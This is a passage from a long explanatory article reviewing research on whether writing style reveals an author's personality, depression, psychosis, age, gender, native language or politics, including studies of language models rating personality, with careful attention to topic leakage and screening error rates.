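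A program that weighs many features together should estimate personality better than any single word category. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, pooled 23 estimates of how well computational methods match Big Five questionnaires. The average correlations ranged from .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to .30 for openness, enough to tell which of two writers scores higher on a trait 58% to 60% of the time. These correlations are only slightly higher than the .23 for all the LIWC categories together.

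Moreno and colleagues also sorted the studies by what information they used:

| Information used | Average correlation, depending on the trait |
|---|---|
| "Syntactic" only | .15 to .20 |
| "Semantic" only | .21 to .30 |
| Both | .37 to .47 |

The "syntactic" row, which covers only three traits, is the closest to an estimate for style, since it includes punctuation, spelling and verb tenses. But it also includes n-grams, which are sequences of neighboring words or letters and can easily reflect a text's topic. The rows come from studies that used different texts and methods, so the high figures for "both" don't prove that adding style to content caused the improvement.

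Other differences between the studies were just as large. Correlations were higher in studies that trained a predictor, and higher in conference papers than in journal articles. One study of 376 people reported a correlation of .78 for openness, while the largest study, with almost 72,000 people, reported .42. Moreno and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but an average of such different results is a poor guide to how well a new method will perform.

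These numbers are modest, but questionnaires meant to measure the same trait often correlate with each other below .50, so no method could match all of them closely.

### Language models as judges

Language models can rate an author's personality from a text without a word list or any training on personality scores, which researchers call zero-shot prediction. An early test, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023), used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 1,000 people from the last 200 Facebook posts of each. The ratings' correlation with self-reports averaged .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, or .29 overall. A correlation of .29 means ranking about 59% of pairs of people correctly. An earlier system trained on Facebook posts had reached .37.

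Peters and Matz gave the models unaltered posts and a prompt to look for personality "in the content they post online". They say they don't know which cues the models used. Posts about parties every weekend are evidence of extraversion whatever function words they contain, so the result can't be credited to style.

Results since then depend heavily on the text and the method. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), five language models could not reliably tell from a text whether its writer was high or low in a trait. Seven commercial models did much better in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), where they rated people from spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their ratings matched self-reports about as well as ratings by friends or family usually do, or better, and the average of all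 the models did best. According to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind*, the study had just over 160 participants, it relied on earlier research for the comparison with friends and family instead of collecting their ratings, and nobody yet knows whether the models use the same signals as human judges.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figures. The study used interview transcripts and questionnaire scores from 518 people. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 mini's estimates barely correlated with the questionnaire scores (−.09 to .16). After fine-tuning on 80% of the participants, GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness on the other 20%. That is enough to identify the higher scorer in about 76% and 72% of pairs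 of people, respectively. The fine-tuned model's correlation for openness was slightly negative.

This result carries a serious risk of topic leakage. The participants came from five earlier projects, on firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each project asked its own questions, so the firefighters, for example, talked about firefighting. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could do well just by recognizing the group. Consistent with this, a simpler method in the same study predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people (.58) than on 414 (.48), as might happen if the useful signal were very coarse. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that this happened because they never tuned the method's settings. Testing the models within each group would help show whether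 they relied on differences between groups, but the study reports only pooled results.

Two other findings suggest that much of the predictive power comes from content. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* describes an experiment in which Peters and colleagues (2024) had 600 people chat with a language model. Correlations averaged about .44 when the chat was designed to assess personality and were lowest when the model acted as an ordinary assistant. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that writing prompts aimed at a particular trait gave better predictions than generic ones, because people then wrote more that was relevant to the trait. Changing the question would be unlikely to make a person's habits with "the" and "of" so much more revealing.

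Removing part of the text is a more direct test. *LEX-EC* (2026) has language models label people's personalities from texts, masks words for emotions and styles of thinking, and has the models label the same texts again. If the labels get worse, the models were probably relying on those words. If they don't, the models may be relying on style or on the remaining words about parties, work and family. To isolate style, researchers would have to mask all the content words and check whether a model can still predict the questionnaire scores.

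Editing by a language model may remove even a real link between style and personality. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that neurotic people used more pronouns and more negative emotion words in their own writing. After language models rewrote the texts, such cues were no longer reliable, and which ones survived depended on the model and the trait.

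## Estimating mental state from style

Neuroticism is the personality trait with the best evidence of a link to function words, and neurotic people are more prone to depression. Researchers have also looked for stylistic signs of depression itself, and of anxiety, psychosis and dementia. They can compare a person's language with a clinician's diagnosis, which is a firmer standard than a personality questionnaire, but many studies don't use a diagnosis.

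### I-talk and depression

The best-studied sign of an author's mental state is I-talk, the use of words like "I" and "me". People use these words more often when their mood is low, and the usual explanation is that low mood turns their attention towards themselves.

Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany. They preregistered the analysis, committing to it before running it. The correlation between depressive symptoms and I-talk, the use of first-person singular pronouns, was .10 (95% confidence interval .07 to .13). The correlation between I-talk and neuroticism was equally weak.

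The correlation was similar for men and women, and it held for "I" and "me" but not for possessives such as "my". It appeared when people talked about personal matters, their identity, or their thoughts at that moment, but not when the topic was impersonal. I-talk is therefore unlikely to reveal much about the mood of someone writing a news report or a manual.

Tackman and colleagues also measured negative emotionality, which is close to neuroticism. Controlling for it substantially shrank the link between depression and I-talk, but controlling for depression did not substantially shrink the link between negative emotionality and I-talk. They concluded that I-talk is a sign of proneness to distress rather than of depression in particular.

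*Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, by Stade, Ungar and colleagues, used clinical interviews and found that I-talk was linked more specifically to depression than to anxiety. The study interviewed 486 people from Philadelphia, of whom 228 were in a major depressive episode and 273 had generalized anxiety disorder (167 had both). Each person answered open questions about recent problems, in about 900 words on average, and trained interviewers rated the severity of both conditions. I-talk correlated with depression at .24 and with anxiety at .15. The correlation with depression was still .17 after controlling for anxiety, but the correlation with anxiety was no longer significant after controlling for depression.

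The two results are compatible because Stade and colleagues controlled for one anxiety disorder, while Tackman and colleagues controlled for a broad tendency to distress, which depression and anxiety share. The correlation was probably higher in Philadelphia partly because participants were asked to talk about their own troubles and ranged from healthy to severely ill.

I-talk may still be useless for telling how ill a patient is. In *Me, myself, and I*, Brockmeyer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2015) asked people to describe one of the saddest and one of the happiest moments of their lives. Among 25 women with anorexia, the rate of first-person singular pronouns in the sad memory correlated with depressive symptoms at .46 and with anxiety at .55. The relationship was also positive among 29 people who had never been depressed, but among 59 patients with major depression, the correlation with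 depressive symptoms was −.03. Pronoun use in the happy memory did not correlate significantly with symptoms in any group.

The depressed patients did use more of these pronouns on average. In sad memories, the pronouns made up 8.9% of words for patients whose depression was not chronic, 8.0% for those with chronic depression and 6.9% for the healthy group, though only the first group differed reliably from the healthy one. Brockmeyer and colleagues suggest that self-focus may matter more in milder depression, or that the questionnaire distinguishes poorly between severe cases. Chance could also have hidden a real correlation, since 59 patients are too few to rule out one of .2.

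The size of the effect also depends on who and what people are talking about. In *Depressed Individuals Use Negative Self-Focused Language When Recalling Recent Interactions* (Nalabandian and Ireland, 2019), 243 students wrote about a recent interaction with someone they cared deeply about. Students who were more depressed used more first-person pronouns and negative emotion words when they wrote about a romantic partner. This pattern was less clear for friends and absent for family. In *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder*, depressed people said "I" more when describing negative memories, and healthy people said it more when describing positive ones.

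The finding also doesn't carry over easily to other languages. Turkish verbs show their subject in the ending, so "geldim" means "I came" without a separate word for "I". In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues, 2026), 445 patients at three Turkish psychiatric clinics completed 24 sentences with openings such as "My mother…". First-person reference was unrelated to symptom severity, even with verb endings counted. Negative emotion words, which are content and not style, correlated with symptoms at .25 to .35. The task may partly explain the lack of a relationship for first-person reference, because an opening such as "I wish I…" largely determines whether people mention themselves.

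In a very large sample, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (Efe, Baldofski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the messages of 6,962 young people who had contacted a German crisis chat. First-person singular pronouns made up 11.6% of their words. Each extra percentage point was associated with 5% higher odds that a counselor had noted psychiatric symptoms. Counselors noted such symptoms for about 70% of users, so for someone who used these pronouns one standard deviation more than average, the probability would be about 72%. The counselors were trained volunteers who recorded what users told them, not clinicians making diagnoses.

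Not every function word should be treated as a marker of style, because how often people use negations can also depend on what they are asked. In the crisis chat, people who used words like "no" and "not" more often were more likely to have symptoms, and in the personality research neurotic people used them slightly more. In the Philadelphia interviews, more anxious people used them less, with a correlation of −.22. Stade and colleagues think this is because the interviewer asked whether people had had difficulties with their family, work, health and so on, and people without difficulties said no.

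### "Always" and "nothing"

Cognitive therapists have long thought that anxious and depressed people tend to think in absolutes. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, looked for this habit in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. They listed 19 absolutist words, such as "always", "nothing" and "completely", and asked clinical psychologists and linguists to check the list. They also subtracted common false positives such as "not completely" and "hello everyone".

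| Forums | Absolutist words, % of all words |
|---|---|
| Controls (general, asthma, diabetes, cancer) | 0.97 |
| Recovery from depression or suicidal thoughts | 1.31 |
| Anxiety | 1.45 |
| Depression | 1.45 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.80 |

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report that the anxiety and depression forums differ from the control forums in their use of absolutist words by more than three standard deviations, which would mean almost no overlap. That figure seems to compare forum averages, which vary much less than individual members do. The standard deviation among members was close to one percentage point, so the difference of 0.48 points is about half a standard deviation. A random member of a depression forum would use more absolutist words than a random member of a control forum roughly 64% of the time.

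These words arguably count as style, because they are neither positive nor negative in themselves and their rate hardly varied between control forums on subjects as different as cancer and student life. The recovery forums had a raised rate even though their posts were full of positive emotion words, so gloomy subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The habit might precede depression and outlast it, or it might be a lasting effect of depression.

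But absolutist words are closer to content than "of" or "the". Someone who writes that "nothing helps" is describing their situation as well as showing a habit of speech, and replacing "nothing" with "little" changes the claim. A program that masks content words would probably remove some absolutist words, such as "completely", and keep others, such as "nothing".

The forum data also showed only which forum people had joined, not whether they were ill. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, tested a German version of the list on people they had assessed in clinical interviews. Of the 144 participants, 48 had major depression, 48 had milder symptoms and 48 had never been depressed. The participants recorded themselves on a smartphone three times a day for two weeks, describing their mood, how they were coping with it,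 and a thought that might improve it.

Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the depressed group's speech and 1.60% of the never-depressed group's, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The group with milder symptoms, at 2.03%, didn't differ significantly from either. People who used more absolutist words had more severe depression at the end of the two weeks, but the words added nothing to a prediction based on severity at the start. (Severity barely changed in that time, so there was little left to predict.)

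Absolutist words were a poor gauge of mood at any given moment. When people said something negative, using more of these words went with a less depressed mood at the time, but a more depressed one 12 to 24 hours later. Bauer and colleagues also accept that their measure may be picking up vagueness instead of absolutism. The most frequent word on the translated German list was "ganz", which can mean "completely" but also "quite", as in "ganz gut" ("fairly good").

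### Psychosis and dementia

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and schizophrenia is the best-known disorder that involves it. Language is more closely tied to schizophrenia than to depression because disorganized speech is one of the symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose schizophrenia. This makes differences in language easier to find, but also slightly circular as evidence.

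*Relationship between grammar and schizophrenia* (Elleuch, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of 1,679 patients and 1,281 healthy people. On average, the patients scored 0.86 standard deviations lower on measures of grammar, so a random patient would score below a random healthy person about 73% of the time. The measures covered both understanding and producing sentences, and the largest deficit was in understanding, which readers can't observe in a text. The analysis excluded written reports and social media posts because the writers might have edited them. The result is therefore good evidence about speech and grammar tests, but not about what a blog's grammar reveals.

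Other researchers measure coherence, or how well the parts of a text fit together. A common method uses a language model to give each word an embedding that reflects its meaning and averages the similarity between neighboring words. These researchers assume that a speaker who jumps between unrelated ideas will get a low score.

He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026) show in *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* that the average similarity between neighboring words can be higher in nonsense than in a normal sentence. With one standard model, "A fox jumped over the tree" scores 0.160 and "fox tree jumped over the a" scores 0.194. They then compared 131 automated measures with human ratings of 6,302 English, Danish and Chinese texts from the general population. Only six measures tracked the ratings consistently in all three languages, mostly with correlations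 weaker than .3, and average similarity between neighboring words was not among them.

Human raters did hear a difference in coherence when He et al. had 94 English speakers describe three pictures for a minute each. The raters, who didn't know the speakers' diagnoses, found 29 people in a first episode of psychosis clearly less coherent than 29 healthy people, and 18 people with chronic schizophrenia somewhat less so. The difference from healthy people was not significant for 18 people whom clinicians considered at high risk of psychosis. *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis* likewise found changes after a first episode that largely didn't extend to people at very high risk.

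Predicting psychosis would be most useful for people at high risk of it. The first results came from *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, which used coherence and sentence complexity to predict who would become psychotic. *Automated Analysis of Recent-Onset and Prodromal Schizophrenia* (Cecchi and Corcoran, 2018) gives the accuracy of these predictions as 100%, but only five participants developed psychosis, too few to set some aside for a separate test. *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018) later applied this kind of analysis to transcripts from an earlier group of high-risk people. The review *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* describes a study of high-risk people that reached 79% accuracy on its test data. If one in five people in such a group developed psychosis, predicting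 that nobody would develop it would be right 80% of the time.

According to the editorial *Natural language processing and artificial intelligence tools*, Kim-Dufor and colleagues trained a program to classify people as not at risk, at risk or in a first episode. It was right 82% of the time, and its most useful cues included coherence, filled pauses such as "um" and, here too, the frequency of "I". A clinician therefore can't identify a person's disorder from a high rate of "I".

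The best-known evidence on dementia comes from the Nun Study, which followed American Catholic sisters into old age. In 1996, David Snowdon and colleagues compared the cognitive test scores of 93 sisters with autobiographies they had written at an average age of 22. Those whose early writing had simpler grammar, or fewer ideas per ten words, tended to score lower some six decades later. Idea density was the better predictor, although it is less purely a matter of style than grammar is. The sisters led similar adult lives, which rules out many other explanations, but the study doesn't show whether the plainer writing was a very early effect of disease or a sign of a mind less able to withstand it. Measures of word similarity also change in Alzheimer's disease and bipolar disorder, as He and colleagues point out, so they are no more specific to one condition than I-talk is.

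### Self-declared diagnoses

Clinical interviews are slow and expensive, so to get thousands of cases, many researchers search social media for people who say they have been diagnosed with depression or who post in a depression forum. They then compare these people with other users. Programs trained on such data can look much more accurate than they would be in a clinic.

One reason is topic leakage. People who announce a diagnosis tend to write about it, and deleting the announcement leaves their posts about therapists and medication. In the forum study of absolutist words, the anxiety forums were 3.2 standard deviations above the controls for those words and 10.0 above for words about anxiety. A program trained to recognize members of these forums could do very well by detecting the topic of their posts.

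The way people are selected also makes the task easier. People who publicly disclose a diagnosis may differ from other users in age, sex and how much they write about themselves, and a program can use any of these differences to tell the groups apart. The cases leave out people who are ill but have never said so or don't know it, though these are the people a screening program would need to find. Some of them will be among the controls, which lowers the measured accuracy rather than raising it.

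Stade and colleagues applied an existing language-based depression score to their interviews and compared it with clinical ratings. Researchers usually train such scores on very large samples, with weaker labels than clinical interviews provide. The score correlated with depression at .12 and with anxiety at .21, and it had no significant relationship with depression after they controlled for anxiety. They also trained new models on the interviews themselves, using content as well as style. These models explained 14% of the variance that depression and anxiety shared, and 5% of the variance specific to depression.

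### What a screening test would get wrong

Suppose a program screens the writing of 1,000 people for depression, and 100 of them are depressed. Its sensitivity (the share of depressed people it flags) and its specificity (the share of other people it doesn't flag) are both 70%.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
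| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 340 people it flags are depressed, or about one in five. The general formula, for a condition with prevalence p, is

share of flagged people who have the condition = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If researchers tested the same program on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, as they often do, 70% of its flags would be correct. That share would be lower in the general population, even though the program is just as accurate there, because healthy people outnumber depressed people nine to one, giving the program more people to flag wrongly. Its overall accuracy of 70% is also lower than the 90% that anyone could get by calling all 1,000 people healthy.

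Even 70% is optimistic for a single stylistic marker. If a marker follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, the averages must be about 1.05 standard deviations apart to give a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. In the study by Bauer and colleagues, the averages for absolutist words were about 0.6 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 61%. About 15% of flagged people would then be depressed. That calculation compares patients with people who have never been depressed. Real screening would also include people with milder symptoms, who used absolutist words at almost the same rate as the patients.

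At 10% prevalence, a program with 70% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 92% for half of its flags to be correct. A weaker program could still help decide who should fill in a short questionnaire, since the people it flags are twice as likely as average to be depressed, but it would miss 30 of every 100 depressed people.

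## Estimating age, gender, native language and political leaning from style

Age, gender and native language are easier to verify than personality or depression. Many bloggers state their age and gender on their profiles, so researchers can collect thousands of labeled authors without a questionnaire or a clinical interview. They can then measure how well style predicts these traits on its own and how much it improves predictions based on topic. Political leaning is harder to study because people with different politics tend to write about different topics.

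### Style alone, content alone, and both

In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (2009), Argamon, Koppel and colleagues trained three classifiers of the same kind for each of four traits, one on style, one on content and one on both. Their style features were the rates of articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns, at several levels of detail. Each "me", for example, counted as that word, as a reference to the speaker and as a pronoun. Their content features were the 1,000 reasonably common words that best separated the groups.

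The classifier learns a weight for each feature in each group. To classify a text, it multiplies each feature's rate in the text by the feature's weight for that group, adds up the results for each group, and picks the group with the highest total. Argamon and colleagues split the texts into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

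The data for age and gender came from 19,320 English-language blogs averaging 7,250 words, with as many women as men in each age group. The data for native language were 1,290 English essays of about 600 to 850 words by university students from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, France, Russia and Spain. The data for neuroticism were essays in which 198 students at the University of Texas wrote down their thoughts for 20 minutes. These students had all scored in the top or bottom third on a questionnaire, which makes the task easier than judging randomly chosen people.

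| Trait | Baseline | Style | Content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| Native language (5 groups) | 20.0% | 65.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Neuroticism (2 groups) | 50.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

Style alone beat the baseline by more than 15 percentage points for every trait. But for age and gender, content also revealed most of what style did. Adding style to content raised accuracy by 1.0 point for gender and 2.2 points for age, removing about 4% and 9% of the content classifier's errors. For native language, adding style made the result worse.

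Neuroticism is the only trait that style predicted better than content did. The style classifier labeled 130 of the 198 essays correctly (66%), and the content classifier 105 (53%). But a classifier that used only the ten most informative content words, which included "worry" and "hurt", reached 68.2%, compared with 63.6% for the ten most informative style features. The full content classifier probably did worse because it used a thousand words, which was too many for so few essays. The 68.2% may be too high, because Argamon and colleagues don't specify whether they chose the ten words using the same essays they tested them on.

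The 65.7% for style is also surprisingly high. In the large meta-analysis of personality and word use, nine function-word categories explained an average of 1.3% of the variance in a trait. A marker of that strength would distinguish the top third of people from the bottom third only about 55% of the time. Argamon and colleagues used much finer categories, which may have helped. Their sample was also only 198 essays, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way.

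### Pronouns, articles and gender

The best stylistic markers of gender in the blogs were personal pronouns, which women used more, and determiners (words like "the" and "this") and prepositions, which men used more. The best content markers included "love", "boyfriend" and "mom" for women, and "system", "software" and "game" for men.

These two lists are related, because someone who describes an argument with her boyfriend needs "I", "he" and "my", while someone who describes how a program works needs "the" and "of". Linguists use the word register for the kind of language that suits a situation and purpose, such as chatting, keeping a diary or giving instructions. If women and men write in different registers, their rates of function words will differ even if a woman and a man would write any given post the same way.

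Suppose women write 60% of their words in diary-like posts and 40% in impersonal ones, while men do the reverse. Suppose also that everyone uses "I" at the rates in Chung and Pennebaker's archive, 5.35% in personal writing and 1.04% in published work. "I" would then make up 3.6% of women's words and 2.8% of men's. A classifier could use this difference to guess gender, even though men and women in this example write each kind of post in the same style. It would also tend to misclassify men who write mostly diary-like posts as women.

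Register is probably not the whole explanation. Argamon and colleagues report that their earlier research found similar markers of gender in fiction and nonfiction, so the difference doesn't come only from men writing more nonfiction. But nonfiction includes memoirs and physics textbooks, so separating it from fiction removes only the coarsest differences in register. A stricter test would give men and women the same writing task.

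Adult bloggers also used more determiners and prepositions than teenagers did. A high rate of "the" and "of" therefore suggests that a writer is male, older or both, and a teenage boy may look like a woman on these features. Because the blogs included equal numbers of women and men in each age group, age couldn't create the overall gender difference, but it could still cause errors in guessing an individual blogger's gender.

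### Age or generation

Teenage bloggers stood out for writing "im", "dont" and "cant" without apostrophes. The other two age groups, 23–27 and 33–47, shared the same five best style markers, all determiners or prepositions. These features distinguish both groups from teenagers, so much of the classifier's success probably came from picking out the teenagers. Identifying every teenager correctly and guessing 23–27 for everyone else would give 85% accuracy. Argamon and colleagues also made the task easier by leaving out bloggers aged 18–22 and 28–32, which they did partly because many of the blogs ran for several years.

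The blogs date from 2006 or earlier, so the 15-year-olds were born around 1990 and the 40-year-olds around 1965. Missing apostrophes might be a habit people grow out of, or a habit of the generation that learned to type in chat windows. In the second case, many of the same people would still write "dont" in their thirties, and a classifier trained on the old blogs would misclassify them as teenagers. Phones that autocorrect "dont" could also remove the habit from the writing of all age groups at once.

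Following the same people for decades would help, but it wouldn't completely separate the three explanations. Suppose the rate of some feature is

a · (age) + b · (year of birth) + c · (year of writing).

The year of writing is the writer's birth year plus their age. If a rate changes steadily with all three, adding any number to the per-year effects of age and birth year, and subtracting it from the per-year effect of the year of writing, leaves every predicted rate unchanged. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data which effects are right, and have to add an assumption, such as that the year of writing makes no difference. That assumption would be wrong for punctuation, which has changed a lot in English books over time.

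### Native language

People who write in a second language carry over habits from their first. Russian, Czech and Bulgarian have no separate word for "the", and in the student essays, speakers of these languages tended to leave it out. Students also overused English words that resemble common ones in their own language. French speakers used "indeed" more often, Russian speakers "over" and Bulgarian speakers "however".

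Spelling mistakes are another clue to native language. Speakers of Romance languages, such as French and Spanish, often write "o" where English has another vowel, as in "outhor" for "author". When Argamon and colleagues added errors and other oddities to the style features, accuracy rose from 65.1% to over 80%, close to the 82.3% for content features.

The content figure is also less trustworthy, because the students hadn't chosen their own topics and their instructions may have differed between countries. The most useful words for recognizing Spanish students included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", the surname of a family in an eighteenth-century English play. For Russian students, they included "crime" and "crimes". Such words reflect the assignment rather than the student's native language, and Argamon and colleagues say the differences in content words are most likely artifacts.

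The assignments may have affected style as well. The best style markers of the French essays included "will" and other verbs about the future, and their best content words included "europe", "identity" and "nation". Essays about the future of Europe would produce both, whatever the writer's native language. A missing "the" is harder to explain by the assignment, because English requires the article in essays on almost any subject.

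### Changing the genre

A classifier may learn markers of age or gender that are specific to one kind of text, and then fail on another. PAN, a long-running series of authorship analysis competitions, tested this in 2016. Organizers gave 22 teams labeled tweets to train on, then ran the teams' software on other kinds of text. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) compares the results with those of 2014, when teams trained and tested on the same kind of text. This table gives the best team's accuracy on each task, with two groups for gender and five for age.

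| Trained on | Tested on | Gender, English | Age, English | Gender, Spanish | Age, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Tweets (2014) | 73.4% | 50.7% | 65.6% | 61.1% |
| Social media | Social media (2014) | 54.2% | 36.5% | 68.4% | 48.9% |
| Tweets | Social media (2016) | 55.8% | 38.8% | 70.3% | 35.9% |
| Tweets | Blogs (2016) | 75.6% | 59.0% | 73.2% | 51.8% |

For English, a classifier trained on tweets did much worse on other social media posts than on tweets, but the change of genre may not be the cause. Teams that had trained on social media posts in 2014 did just as badly on the same test set, and a program that guessed gender at random happened to get 54.0%. The clearest loss from changing genre was for age in Spanish, where the best accuracy fell from 48.9% to 35.9%.

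The best results were mostly higher on blogs than on tweets, contrary to what one might expect. One possible reason is that the organizers had found and labeled the bloggers the same way as the Twitter users, so the two groups may have been similar people. The English blog test also had only 78 authors. The best gender score was 59 correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66% to 85%, and as the highest of 21 scores, it probably benefited from luck.

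The random baseline makes the age results look better than they are. Random guessing got the age right 19% of the time on the English blogs. But 32 of the 78 bloggers were aged 35–49, also the largest age group among the Twitter users, so always guessing 35–49 would be right 41% of the time. Only 8 of the 21 teams did better than that.

Dutch gave the weakest results. Teams trained their systems on tweets and tested them on 500 students' reviews, and the best system identified gender correctly 61.8% of the time. Only 5 of 18 teams beat the random baseline of 53%. PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017) reports on a competition that used tweets for both training and testing, where the best team averaged 82.5% for gender across Arabic, English, Portuguese and Spanish. The languages and datasets also differ, so the gap of about 20 points doesn't precisely measure how much a change of genre reduces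 accuracy.

In 2017, the teams also had to identify the national or regional variety of a writer's language, such as Irish or Australian English. The best team averaged 91.8%, against 26.5% for the statistical baseline. For English, which had six varieties, it got 89.9%. Dialect words and spellings help, but so do the names of local places and politicians.

None of these scores measures style alone. Most of the 2016 teams that described their methods mixed function words and punctuation with ordinary vocabulary, and one searched for phrases such as "my wife" and "my girlfriend". Some of the age labels may also be wrong, because when a Twitter user's profile didn't give a birth date, the organizers estimated age from the year the person had started a degree. Anyone who had started between 1997 and 2006 went into the 25–34 group, including people who had started at 40.

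### Partisan and mainstream news

If political leaning affects style, a classifier should be able to identify it without using the issues a text discusses. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues tested this in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2018), using 1,627 articles that nine publishers posted on seven workdays in September 2016, shortly before the US presidential election. Three of the publishers were mainstream, three were extremely partisan on the left and three on the right. They always tested the classifier on publishers that were not in its training data, so it couldn't rely on one publisher's house style.

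The style features included function words, parts of speech, short strings of characters and readability scores. The researchers compared these features with a topic classifier that used the words in the articles.

| Task | Always guessing the largest group | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan or mainstream | 51% | 75% | 71% |
| Left, right or mainstream | 51% | 60% | 64% |
| Fake or real (partisan articles only) | 61% | 55% | 52% |

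Style was slightly better than topic at separating partisan from mainstream news. When the classifiers also had to tell left from right, topic was better. The style classifier recognized only 20% of the left-wing articles and labeled two thirds of the rest as right-wing.

This led Potthast and colleagues to suspect that the far left and far right write alike. To test this, they trained a classifier on only right-wing and mainstream articles, then gave it left-wing ones. It labeled 74% of them right-wing. A classifier trained on only left-wing and mainstream articles labeled 66% of the right-wing ones left-wing, compared with 48% for the topic classifier.

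They also used a method called unmasking, which trains a classifier to separate two sets of articles and then repeatedly removes the features that help it most. If accuracy falls quickly, the two sets differed in only a few ways. It fell fastest for left-wing and right-wing articles, which again suggests that their styles are similar.

These results are good evidence that the partisan publishers had something in common, but it may not have been politics. Articles from the mainstream publishers (ABC News, CNN and Politico) averaged 692 words, while those from the partisan publishers, which included Occupy Democrats and Right Wing News, averaged roughly 400. The classifier may have learned to distinguish newsroom reports from short, opinionated posts. Some of the style features, such as strings of characters and counts of words from themed dictionaries, could also reflect subject matter.

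### Conservatives and nouns

In the study that best rules out topic as an explanation, everyone completed the same sentences. Cichocka, Bilewicz and colleagues (2016), in *On the Grammar of Politics*, expected conservatives to prefer nouns, based on research suggesting that conservatives have a stronger need for order and certainty and that nouns make a quality sound more permanent. For example, "Magda is an optimist" sounds more settled than "Magda is optimistic".

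In the first test, 189 Polish students completed ten sentences by choosing between two options, one of which was a noun. They chose the noun 4.3 times on average. Choosing nouns correlated with social conservatism (.16) but not with economic conservatism. With a correlation of .16, guessing that the student who chose more nouns is the more socially conservative of two would be right about 55% of the time. Preferring nouns to adjectives also correlated with conservatism (.21), but preferring nouns to verbs did not (.02), although the theory predicts both.

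The second test was in Lebanon and used Arabic, which can form complete sentences from nouns alone, such as "Ali scientist". The correlation with social conservatism was .29. This estimate is based on only 68 people and three sentences, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .05 to .49.

For the third test, Cichocka and colleagues counted nouns in 101 major speeches by US presidents from Franklin D. Roosevelt to Barack Obama. Nouns made up about 26% of the words in Republican speeches and 25% in Democratic ones, a difference of half a standard deviation. A random Republican speech would contain a higher share of nouns than a random Democratic one about 64% of the time. But the speeches came from 13 presidents, too few to separate a party's style from the habits of particular presidents and their speechwriters. The analysis adjusted for each speech's year and type,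 but not for its topic.

Only the first two of the three tests hold the subject constant. They measure which of two wordings people prefer, not how often people use nouns in their own writing.

Pacific Standard's *Ideologically Speaking, You Are What You Tweet* describes a study by Karolina Sylwester and Matthew Purver in which conservatives on Twitter used "the" more than liberals did. This points in a similar direction, because "the" comes before a noun. PsyPost's *Study finds people's conservative and liberal traits show up in their Twitter* reports that liberals used "I" and "me" more, and conservatives "we" and "our". However, men and older writers also use "the" more, and both groups lean conservative on average in the United States, so it is hard to know which trait the word reflects without matching people by age and gender. Topic could matter too, since tweets about the government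 or the economy need "the" more than tweets about the writer's own day.

Readers may also infer an author's politics from the author's choice between synonyms, which keeps the subject roughly the same. Kish, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports an experiment in which people recognized Republican wording better than Democratic wording. But synonyms are not purely a matter of style, since "death tax" refers to the same tax as "estate tax" but also expresses an opinion of it.

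### Do conservatives speak more simply?

Researchers have often found that conservative politicians use simpler language than liberal ones, mostly in the United States and Britain. The largest test is by Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues (2019), in *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, who analyzed 381,609 speeches from European parliaments, party congresses and heads of government. They measured complexity with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

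0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

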